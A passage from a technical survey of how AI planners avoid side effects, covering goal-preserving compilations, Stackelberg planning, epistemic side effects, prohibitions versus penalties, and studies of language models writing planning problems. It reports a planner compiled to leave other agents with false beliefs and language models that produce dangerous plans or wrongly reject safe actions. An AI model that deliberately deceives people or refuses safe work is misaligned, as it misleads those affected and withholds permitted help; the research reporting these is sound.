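|---|---|---|---|
| $\checkmark_h^k$ | *ended*, $R_k(h)$, and $noted_h$ is false | adds $noted_h$ | 0 |
| $\times_h$ | *ended*, and $noted_h$ is false | adds $noted_h$ | $w(h)$ |

The compiled goal requires *ended* and $noted_h$ for every plan $h$ on the list. A plan of $m$ steps adds $m + 1$ check actions and one cross action, so the visitor's two-step plan adds four. This compilation is essentially Keyder and Geffner's treatment of a soft goal on a formula. Here the formula is a disjunction of the conjunctions $R_k(h)$, because the visitor needs only one of them to be true.

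Unlike $forgo$, the cross action $\times_h$ doesn't require the condition to have failed, so the planner can apply it even when the visitor's plan still works. A wasteful compiled plan can therefore include a penalty for harm the robot didn't do. In their technical appendix, Klassen and colleagues prove that the compiled cost is never lower than the true score, and that the two are equal when the compiled plan is optimal. If all weights are 1 and a satisficing planner returns a plan with a cost of 2, the robot blocks at most two plans, and possibly none.

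### Letting the other agents try

Protecting goals is harder, because no fluent records whether the beaver can still reach the tree. A formula could in principle describe all the final states from which the beaver can reach it, but that formula may be exponentially long, and the compiler would have to solve the beaver's problem from every state in which the truck might finish in order to write it. Klassen and colleagues instead have the planner find a plan for the beaver as part of its own plan.

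For the truck that saves the tree and the fountain, the compiled plan runs as follows:

1. The truck drives to the factory and cleans three cells on the way.
2. A *clone* action, available only once the truck has reached its goal, copies the value of every fluent and ends the truck's turn.
3. A *reset* action gives the beaver its turn. The beaver walks to the tree, and a check action records this at no cost.
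4. Another *reset* restores the copied state, with the beaver back where it started. The beaver cannot reach the wood, so the planner applies the cross action at a cost of 1.
5. A third *reset* restores the state again and gives the raccoon its turn. The raccoon walks to the fountain by its new path, and the planner applies the check action.

The total cost is 1, for the one blocked goal. A program then discards the steps from *clone* onwards and gives the truck the remaining steps. The animals' walks are only evidence that they could reach their goals.

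In this version, too, the cross action doesn't require the goal to be unreachable, and adding that requirement would be hard. The planner can show that a goal is reachable by giving one plan, but showing that it is unreachable means ruling out every plan, which a precondition on a single state cannot do. If a satisficing planner fails to find the raccoon's new path, it will apply the cross action and overstate the harm.

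The copying needs conditional effects, since *clone* must record whether each fluent is currently true or false. The 2021 version avoided them by keeping a separate copy of the world for each future goal. The acting agent's actions changed all the copies at once, and each goal was a soft goal in its own copy. With 100 fluents, three agents and 20 future goals, the 2021 version needs 2,121 fluents and the 2022 version needs 225.

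Compiled plans can also become much longer than they do with ordinary soft goals, because they contain a complete plan for every goal that the planner shows to be reachable. In the worst case, the shortest compiled plan is exponentially long.

### Results on twelve problems

Klassen and colleagues tested all three kinds of preservation on the wildlife problem and on problems adapted from planning competitions. The agents in the competition problems are aircraft carrying passengers (zeno), robots that paint floor tiles and cannot stand on painted ones (floortile), and hoists that move crates (storage). They chose domains in which agents can seriously obstruct each other, and set all weights to 1. Three of the storage problems gave identical counts and share a row.

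| Problem | Plans listed | Blocked by standard plan | Blocked by fluent-preserving plan | Blocked by policy-preserving plan | Goals listed | Blocked by standard plan | Blocked by fluent-preserving plan | Blocked by goal-preserving plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wildlife | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| zeno-a | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| zeno-b | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
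| zeno-c | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| floortile-a | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| floortile-b | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| floortile-c | 8 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| storage-a | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| storage-b | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| storage-c, c2, c3 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The evidence for protecting plans is fairly strong. With the shared row counted once, standard planning blocks 40 of the 52 listed plans, fluent-preserving planning blocks 33, and policy-preserving planning blocks 11. The policy-preserving runs used an optimal planner, so the acting agent could not have avoided blocking those 11.

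There is much less evidence for protecting goals, because standard planning blocked a goal in only three of the ten rows. In two of those, floortile-c and storage-c, minimizing changed fluents was enough to prevent this. Only on the wildlife problem, which the researchers designed for this purpose, did the goal-preserving compilation keep goals achievable that both other methods blocked.

The number of fluents a plan changes can be a poor measure of how much it harms other agents. On the wildlife problem, the fluent-preserving plan made 13 changes instead of 17 but still blocked all three animals' goals. In floortile-a, the fluent-preserving plan made two changes instead of six but blocked a goal that the standard plan had left achievable.

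All three compilations were slow. The next table gives the total time in seconds for compiling and planning on some of the problems.

| Problem | Standard | Fluent-preserving | Policy-preserving | Goal-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wildlife | 0.5 | 21.0 | 7.1 | 38.6 |
| zeno-a | 0.5 | 28.2 | 27.1 | 40.6 |
| floortile-c | 0.5 | 21.3 | 7.4 | 99.7 |
| storage-c | 0.4 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 17.1 |
| storage-c2 | 0.4 | 54.2 | 58.8 | 31.1 |
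| storage-c3 | 0.4 | 213.3 | 209.6 | 102.2 |

Every compilation took more than ten times as long as standard planning on every problem. Storage-c2 and storage-c3 add one or two irrelevant duplicates of every object except the agents to storage-c. Standard planning took no longer on them, but the fluent-preserving method took 27 times as long on storage-c3 as on storage-c. The compiler first wrote out every action for every combination of objects, relevant or not. Compiling the general descriptions of actions instead, as Mantenoglou and colleagues later did for trajectory requirements, might avoid much of this growth.

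The goal-preserving method was the slowest on the first ten problems and the fastest on the last two, but its times are not directly comparable with those of the other methods. Because it uses conditional effects, the researchers could not run it on the same planner as the others, so they ran LAMA until it finished its search.

### What the weights mean

If the modeller sets each weight to the probability that the next agent to act will be $i$ with goal $\hat{G}$, a goal-preserving plan maximizes the chance that the next agent can reach its goal. Suppose the probability is 0.2 that the beaver comes next and wants the tree, 0.2 that the beaver comes next and wants the wood, and 0.6 that the raccoon comes next. Saving the tree and the wood then scores 0.6, while saving the tree and the fountain scores 0.2, so the two plans no longer tie.

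Probabilities also make the score less dependent on how the modeller describes the world. Adding fluents for the same broken vase doesn't change the score, because only blocked goals count. Listing one goal twice under different names would count it twice if all weights were 1, but not if the modeller divides its probability between the two entries. Klassen and McIlraith suggest learning the probabilities from experience, since many goals recur. Visitors to a library, for example, usually want to borrow a book. A modeller could also use the weights to express how important each goal is, or to preserve options that other agents will probably never use.

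The list must contain only goals that were reachable at the start. Otherwise the truck could reduce its penalty by making an unreachable goal reachable, and the planner could trade harm to one animal against help for another. The modeller may want that, but the score would no longer measure only side effects.

Klassen and colleagues call their treatment of the future "somewhat myopic" because it considers only the next goal, not a sequence of goals. If the robot leaves one clean pan in the kitchen, each of two roommates could cook a meal with it, because the *reset* action restores the pan before the second roommate tries. The plan therefore scores 0, although in practice the second roommate may find the pan dirty. The method also assumes that the other agents wait until the acting agent has finished, so it cannot prevent collisions or competition between agents working at the same time.

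A goal counts as preserved even if it has become much harder to reach. The raccoon's new path could be a hundred times as long as the old one without affecting the goal score. Klassen and colleagues suggest using action costs to correct this. They also warn that an agent might disrupt the environment further to protect the listed goals, and so block unlisted ones.

When no such list exists, a planner can still count changed facts instead. *Planning with Minimal Disruption* recommends this for an agent that must solve one task after another in the same environment. In its delivery example, two plans have the same cost, but only one returns the truck to its starting point, which may be a depot where later deliveries begin.

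### When the first agent wants to hinder the second

An agent that can calculate how to keep others' goals reachable could use similar calculations to put them out of reach. Speicher, Steinmetz and colleagues study this opposite problem in *Stackelberg Planning* (2018). A leader acts first, and a follower then takes the lowest-cost plan to its goal. The leader only aims to raise the cost of the follower's plan as much as possible while keeping its own cost low.

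The purpose is usually defensive. In network security, the leader can be a defender who applies software updates and the follower an attacker. In transport, the leader can be an imaginary saboteur who shows how much damage a road network can take. Speicher and colleagues treat a low cost for the leader and a high cost for the follower as separate objectives, and look for every leader plan that no other plan dominates.

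In an example from Torralba, Speicher and colleagues' *Faster Stackelberg Planning via Symbolic Search and Information Sharing*, the follower drives from town I to town G, and the leader can walk between towns and block certain roads.

| Leader's plan | Leader's cost | Follower's cost |
|---|---|---|
| do nothing | 0 | 5 |
| block the road from A to G | 1 | 16 |
| walk to D and block the road to E | 3 | 5 |
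| walk to G and block both roads into it | 3 | no route left |

The third plan is useless, since it costs 3 and does not slow the follower. The other three are undominated, and a defender can choose among them.

The standard method searches through the leader's possible plans and solves a separate planning problem for the follower after each one. Torralba and colleagues save some of this work with regression. They derive the condition "car at I and road from A to G open" from the follower's first route. Wherever that condition holds, the follower can reach G for 5 or less, so they don't need to plan its route again. Klassen and colleagues use the same calculation to protect another agent's plan.

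This problem is much harder to compile into ordinary planning. The beaver's walk can be part of the truck's compiled plan because both problems only require finding a plan that works. A Stackelberg leader has to find a plan after which every possible reply by the follower fails or costs too much, and a list of actions cannot directly represent all those replies. *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification* (Behnke and Steinmetz, 2024) makes this difference precise. Without a limit on plan length, Stackelberg planning is PSPACE-complete, like ordinary planning. When all plans must have polynomial length, ordinary planning is NP-complete, but Stackelberg planning is complete for $\Sigma_2^P$, the class one level above NP.

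Unless those two classes are equal, any polynomial-size compilation of Stackelberg planning into ordinary planning must sometimes make plans exponentially longer. For goal preservation under the same limit, deciding whether the acting agent can keep its score below a given number stays in NP, because anyone can check a "yes" by following the acting agent's plan and one short plan for each goal it preserves.

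Stackelberg planning can also be hard where ordinary planning is easy. If every action has one effect and its preconditions only require facts to be true, ordinary planning is in P, but deciding whether the leader can make the follower's goal unreachable is NP-complete. Aghighi and Jonsson found the same increase in difficulty when they added soft goals to problems of this type.

### Changes to what others know

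A plan can hinder somebody without making any goal unreachable. If a robot moves the plates to another cupboard, its owner can still get them but may look in the wrong place. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, use that term for changes to an agent's knowledge or beliefs that the objective did not specify. The robot may create a false belief by changing something when nobody is looking, or leave somebody not knowing where a thing is. Even a true belief can be harmful, for example if it spoils a surprise party.

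Their method comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards. It extends a method from Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, which adds other agents' expected future reward to the acting agent's own. Depending on how much weight the others get, the resulting behaviour ranges from self-centred to selfless. In the 2023 version, the robot's extra reward when it finishes is proportional to

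$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,V(h, s)\,],$$

where $V(h, s)$ is the reward a person can expect from state $s$ after having observed $h$. The observations matter because people act on what they have seen, which may not match the actual state.

Klassen and colleagues tested this in a small simulated kitchen, where a robot cooks a meal and a person comes in afterwards. The person cannot see the robot at work or look inside closed cupboards. The table shows how much reward the person loses compared with the robot's most considerate behaviour.

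| Situation | Robot considers what the person has seen | Robot ignores the person | Robot assumes the person sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| person looks for dishes | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| person looks for utensils | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| person looks for dishes, in one cupboard only | 0 | cannot finish | 0 |
| a sign warns of a wet floor | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| a cupboard contains expired food | 0 | 8 | 8 |

In the first three situations, the considerate robot spends extra time putting everything back where the person expects it. The robot that assumes full knowledge puts all the items in the right-hand cupboard, which would be the best place for them if the person knew they were there. Only the considerate robot walks around the wet-floor sign instead of knocking it over. In the last situation, the considerate robot closes the cupboard so that the person doesn't find the expired food and eat it.

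Klassen and colleagues wrote the possible human policies by hand, so the experiments show what a robot can do with a good model of the person, but not how it could get one. The reward also penalizes a false belief only if it leaves the person worse off, so a robot could leave its owner misinformed about matters that never affect what the owner does.

A planner can penalize false beliefs directly only if its states include facts about beliefs. In *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, Klassen, Muise and McIlraith use an existing compilation to turn statements such as "the robot believes that Alice believes the key is in the drawer" into ordinary fluents. They attach soft goals to these fluents and turn the soft goals into costs using essentially Keyder and Geffner's method. A program can generate the soft goals, for example by creating one for each agent and fact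 that is satisfied when the agent's belief about the fact is correct.

They tested this on problems in which agents move around and make announcements that may be false. A problem with eight agents had 128 preferences for correct beliefs, but at most 64 could hold together, since no agent can believe both a fact and its opposite. Given 30 seconds to search, LAMA satisfied 63, 37 and 60 of them on three such problems, though the 37 was not the best possible. In another test, the preferences were for the other agents to be wrong, and on one of the same problems LAMA found a plan that left 52 false beliefs. The compilation works equally well for informing and deceiving, depending on which preferences the modeller supplies.

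The planning problem grows quickly when it includes beliefs about beliefs. With ten facts and four agents, there are 160 statements about what one agent believes or considers possible, and 1,280 with one more level, such as what Alice thinks Bob believes. Klassen and colleagues expect that many useful preferences need only one or two levels of belief.

Later work often treats other people's beliefs as part of the task. The planner in *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (2024) tracks a person's possibly false beliefs during a joint task. It schedules communication to correct the ones that matter for the task and may leave the others alone. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) uses the term "epistemic side effects" for what a person learns by watching a robot act. These can be helpful, because the robot need not explain an effect the person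 has just seen.

*EnactToM* (2026), a set of test problems for agents that must reason about each other's knowledge, compiles such goals into ordinary planning. In one problem, a bowl must be on a table, and one agent must know that a second agent knows this. The second agent is in the room with the bowl and can send the first a limited number of messages. The compiler creates one fluent for the second agent's knowledge of the fact and another for the first agent's knowledge of that knowledge. The latter is a hard goal, so a plan that puts the bowl on the table but leaves the first agent uninformed is not a solution.

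## Forbidding harm or putting a price on it

Under the penalties that protect the beaver and the raccoon, the truck can still block one animal's path to save another's. Soft goals always allow such trades, because a planner will give up a soft goal whenever doing so gains more than the goal is worth. A designer who finds this unacceptable for some harm can forbid that harm instead, but then there may be no plan.

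### The price at which the vase breaks

Suppose a closed door is still worth 3 to the robot's owner and the vase is worth $v$. The net benefit is then −4 for plan A, $v - 9$ for plan B and $v - 8$ for plan C. Plan C beats plan A only if $v$ is above 4.

| Value of the vase | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −4 | −6 | −5 | A |
| 4 | −4 | −5 | −4 | A or C |
| 10 | −4 | 1 | 2 | C |

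In general, a soft goal $p$ is safe if its value is greater than the gap between the best plan that gives it up and the best plan that keeps it, leaving out the value of $p$ itself:

$$u(p) > \max_{\pi \not\models p} u(\pi) \;-\; \max_{\pi \models p}\,\big[u(\pi) - u(p)\big].$$

For the vase, the gap is −4 − (−8) = 4. An owner who would accept at most 3 units of extra effort to save the vase should want the robot to break it, since saving it takes 4.

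The threshold depends on the robot's surroundings and on the owner's other preferences. If boxes in the hall added 7 to the cost of plans B and C, the threshold would rise to 11, and the robot would break a vase worth 10. If the owner stopped caring about the door, the threshold would be 5, so a vase worth 4.5 would no longer be safe. A designer who sets the vase's value in advance cannot check it against every room where the robot will work.

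It seems wrong to weigh some harms against other goals at all. Klassen and colleagues cite Stuart Russell's example of a robot that goes to fetch coffee and kills everyone in its way. Few people would want a planner to weigh those deaths against a longer route.

### When a prohibition leaves no plan

Making "vase intact" a hard goal rules out plan A regardless of the numbers. But if every route to the study meant breaking the vase, no plan would satisfy both this goal and the hard goal of delivering the cup, so the cup would stay in the hall. That is the right outcome if a person is in the way instead of a vase, but perhaps not if the vase is cheap and the delivery is urgent.

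Giving the vase a very high value would not have this result, because the delivery would still be compulsory. The designer could instead make the delivery a soft goal too. If plan A were the only way to deliver the cup, and the delivery were worth $d$, plan A would have a net benefit of $d - 4$ and doing nothing would have a net benefit of 13. The robot would then break the vase only if the delivery were worth more than 17.

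Prohibitions can also be too broad. A rule that the study door must never be open prevents every delivery, because the robot has to open the door to get in. With many such rules, a planner that finds no solution does not show which one to relax unless it also looks for conflicts among them.

A designer can combine the two approaches, for example by forbidding injury to people and penalizing damage to furniture. Keyder and Geffner's compilation allows this because it leaves the original hard goals unchanged.

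### Conditions that must never hold

A hard goal constrains only the final state, so the robot may break something and repair it afterwards. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies a stricter prohibition, the avoid condition, which is a formula that must be false at the start and after every action. It is the compulsory version of an "always" preference.

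Steinmetz and colleagues tested three ways of compiling an avoid condition into an ordinary problem. The first adds the condition's negation to the goal and to every action's preconditions. The second uses an automaton that blocks all further actions once the condition becomes true. The third defines a derived fact, "avoid", that is true whenever the condition holds, and requires that fact to be false before any action.

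The simplest alternative needs no compilation. The planner discards every state in which the avoid condition holds as it searches. This can still waste time. Suppose a one-way door leads into a passage that the vase blocks. Once the robot enters, the vase is still intact, but the robot can no longer reach the study without breaking it. With pruning alone, the planner may explore every movement within the passage before it gives up.

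To recognize such situations earlier, Steinmetz and colleagues use traps, which are sets of states from which no plan can reach the goal without making the avoid condition true. Their program describes traps by short combinations of facts and learns new ones when the search reaches a dead end. They also tried grouping states into a smaller graph, in which a planner can discard a group if every path from it to the goal passes through a forbidden group.

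The table shows how many problems each method solved. The last column is for the version that both calculates traps in advance and learns them during the search.

| Task | Problems | Added preconditions | Automaton | Derived fact | Pruning | Traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| find any plan | 573 | 43 | 93 | 152 | 271 | 279 |
| find a lowest-cost plan | 573 | 34 | 110 | not run | 192 | 198 |
| prove that no plan exists | 290 | 37 | 40 | 65 | 83 | 139 |

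Compilation did far worse here than it did for soft goals, largely because the formulas were complicated. Many of the test problems forbid certain combinations of roads, such as "roads 1 and 2, or roads 3 and 4". The negation of ten such pairs is a conjunction of ten disjunctions. The planner's standard preprocessing expands this into as many as $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ conjunctions, and the first compilation requires this expansion for every action. A ban on breaking one vase needs no such expansion, since the compiler can remove the actions that break it. The results are therefore evidence against compiling complicated prohibitions with this software, but provide little evidence about simple ones.

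Traps helped most in proving that no plan exists. This matters to a designer who forbids harm, because if the planner runs out of time, the designer can't tell whether the task is impossible without the harm or just difficult.

### Putting the task first, with some slack

A middle course between forbidding harm and putting a price on it is to limit how much worse the robot may do its task in order to avoid harm. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein first proposed this limit in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020), and they call it the slack in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022). The planner first finds the best possible performance on the task. It then chooses a plan with the least harm among those that fall short of that performance by no more than the slack.

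Saisubramanian and colleagues prefer this to adding harm and cost because the two may have different units, such as the time to push a box and the money to clean a rug. A weighted sum also needs careful tuning and does not guarantee how well the agent will do its task.

The robot's lowest-cost delivery costs 4. If breaking the vase is the only harm that counts, a slack of 5 allows plan B and any smaller slack leads to plan A. In a classical planning problem, this amounts to oversubscription planning with a budget of 4 plus the slack, so methods for fixed budgets apply.

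Saisubramanian and colleagues also give an algorithm for finding the smallest slack that avoids all harm. It solves the problem once with all actions allowed and once without the harmful ones, and takes the difference between the two results. For the vase, this is 9 − 4 = 5. If the second problem has no solution, the algorithm returns infinity and the user has to choose a slack. Because the method assigns harm to single actions, this would happen if opening the study door counted as harm, even though plan C shuts the door again.

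A slack limits the effort spent on avoiding harm, however serious the harm is. With a slack of 4, the robot breaks the vase even if it is priceless, while a slack of 50 may all be used to reduce harm only slightly. Saisubramanian and colleagues limit their method to side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical, which leaves the most serious harms to be handled by prohibitions.

### What the model leaves out

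Penalties, prohibitions and slack all depend on the planning model. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise argued in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) that this dependence will become more dangerous as programs learn models from data. People who build a model by hand for one task usually write the goal along with it, and the goal covers the parts of the model that matter. With a learned model, the person who writes the goal may not know which fluents exist or how the planner will interpret them.

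The paper describes six ways a goal can end up incomplete. The last column of the table is about whether the compilation that adds a soft goal for every fluent would help.

| Source of the gap | Example | Would default soft goals help? |
|---|---|---|
| the person does not foresee an effect | nobody thinks of the vase | yes, if the model includes it |
| the person misreads what a fluent means | "small" covers cups but not vases | not reliably |
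| the person does not know that a fluent exists | the owner never sees "vase intact" in the list | yes |
| the model has no symbol for the effect | there is no fluent for the vase | no |
| the model predicts the wrong effects | in the model, driving across the hall is harmless | no |
| the person expects common sense | the owner assumes that vases go without saying | partly |

Forbidding a harm works no better than penalizing it when the model has no symbol for the harm or predicts the wrong effects. If the model wrongly predicts that the vase will survive, a planner can prove that "vase broken" never holds, and the robot will still break the vase when it carries out the plan.

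Learned models may also help, because their larger sets of fluents could let a planner detect changes its user never considered. This works only if the learning program records effects unrelated to the task it was trained on, and Klassen and colleagues call for more research on learning such effects. They also suggest monitoring side effects while a plan is running and building test problems with deliberately incomplete goals, since planning competitions use problems whose goals are assumed to be complete.

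### Asking people which side effects matter

A planner can ask about a side effect before causing it. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which the agent initially assumes it may not change any feature it is unsure about. If it can still do its task, it proceeds without asking. Otherwise, it asks a person which features it may change, choosing its questions to limit how much worse its plan could be than the best permitted one. In a later version, the agent stops if it finds that harm is unavoidable. The method forbids these changes by default and allows exceptions that a person has approved, and nobody has to quantify the harm.

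A planner can also produce several different plans and let the user choose. Klassen and colleagues point out that this can help even when the model has no symbol for a harm, because the user may notice that a plan goes through the vase. But comparing whole plans takes effort that people can't always spare.

Saisubramanian and colleagues have the agent learn the penalties from feedback. They tested this with a simulated agent that pushes a box across a 15-by-15 grid, where one type of floor carries a penalty of 5 and another a penalty of 10. An oracle stood in for the human adviser and gave feedback in different forms:

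| Feedback | What the agent learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| exact penalties for randomly chosen actions | how bad each action is | people can rarely give exact numbers |
| approval or disapproval of such actions | which actions are harmful | mild and severe harm look the same |
| corrections while the agent works | a better action in that state | someone has to watch all the time |
| demonstrations of the task | where its own plan differs | it treats every difference as harmful |

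Corrections needed the fewest samples when harm was avoidable. Exact penalties and strict approval also reduced harm considerably after 500 samples. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but they did not always minimize harm, even when the agent received more of them. The agent learned less well when the researchers removed the type of floor from its description of the world. It could then get opposite answers about what looked like the same action in the same state, so feedback couldn't make up for the missing floor type.

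Sometimes it is easier to change the room. Saisubramanian and colleagues let a person make small changes, such as removing a rug, as long as the agent can still do its task well enough. The robot's owner could put the vase on a shelf, and plan A would then leave it intact.

### Planning problems written by language models

Language models can also help fill in a planning model or a goal by translating plain instructions into PDDL. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six models from 2025 on 90 goals from eight planning domains, half of them based on video games. Employees of the researchers' company wrote the goals, and people without PDDL experience wrote more than half. The models correctly translated 92 to 96 percent of the goals.

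The test included 45 goals that the available fluents could not express, and the correct answer was to say so. The models wrote a PDDL goal for two to four of these anyway. Such errors could be dangerous when a goal is meant to prevent side effects. If the owner asks the robot to spare the vase and the model has no fluent for it, a plausible but unrelated formula would make the owner think the vase was safe. Balyo and colleagues found many more errors of this kind before they added examples of inexpressible goals to the prompt.

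Restrictions seem to be harder than goals for language models to handle. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) added one-sentence constraints to standard planning problems. The models either planned directly or wrote a formal problem for a planner to solve. Across four models, four formal languages and four datasets, the extra sentence consistently halved performance. *LexiCon* (2025) found that GPT-5 and other reasoning models did worse as planners when the constraints on a plan's states became tighter.

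Writing the whole model is harder still. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, asked five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to describe situations formally: who is involved, what they can do, what may happen next and what each of them can observe. Of the 135 game models generated for nine simple games, 134 ran correctly but only 28 matched the researchers' reference versions. Most of the errors were additions. In one game, for example, Claude Opus 5 added bid levels that the instructions ruled out.

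In open-ended situations, four of the five language models mostly erred by omission, covering only 21 to 38 percent of the expected features. Claude Opus 5 covered 72 percent but added more features that the researchers did not expect. Omissions and additions both affect a planner that counts side effects, because an extra fluent changes the count and a missing one leaves harm uncounted. A mismatch is not always a mistake, since people can reasonably describe the same situation in several ways. Djaffal and colleagues did not test how the differences would affect plans.

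A program that writes planning problems may also decide whether to forbid a harm or penalize it without asking the user. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, the translator can turn "never bring kids shopping" into an avoid condition, but the user decides in each round whether to enforce it. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) describes language-model agents that write PDDL, one of which is instructed to remove "optional penalty payments" that allow violations. A forgo action is such a penalty. If this agent removed the forgo actions from the robot's compiled problem, the only option left for each soft goal would be its collect action, so every soft goal would become compulsory.

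Language models often overlook harms that nobody mentions. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, built 12,279 planning tasks with hidden dangers. In one, a robot has to put down a knife, and leaving it on the table is dangerous because a child is nearby. The researchers encoded each danger as a conditional effect but withheld it from the language models.

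On a harder set of 1,044 tasks, the best planner, Gemini 3 Pro, failed to produce a working plan for only 0.4 percent of tasks, but more than 28 percent of its plans were dangerous. Among 18 open models with between 3 billion and 671 billion parameters, the share of working plans ranged from 0.4 to 99.3 percent. The share of plans that avoided danger, whether or not they worked, stayed between 38 and 57 percent. An ordinary planner with the full descriptions could avoid the dangers by treating them as forbidden. The language models that planned best mainly failed to recognize the harm, while most of the others also planned poorly.

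Language models do much better when they judge one action at a time. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) gave nine of them 1,000 household actions to judge as safe or unsafe, such as wiping a stove burner that might be hot. The best model was right 92.6 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro recognized 99.2 percent of the unsafe actions, but when it had to plan whole tasks in rooms with about 12 hazards each, it finished safely only 78 percent of the time, and no other model reached 65 percent. This suggests using language models to identify harmful actions and a planner to search for the plan. The models' false alarms would then become unnecessary prohibitions, and Gemini 3 Pro wrongly rejected 23 percent of the safe actions.

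Farag and colleagues also used language models to score the severity of 41 causes of harm from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 ranked them in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.94. Three people from the researchers' organization then compared 30 pairs of hazards from different severity levels, and a majority agreed with the models' scores on 28.

This is good evidence that language models can rank harms, but a planner also needs a number for how much extra cost to accept to avoid each one. If a language model valued the vase at 3.5 and the closed door at 3, the ranking would be correct, but the robot would still drive through the vase.
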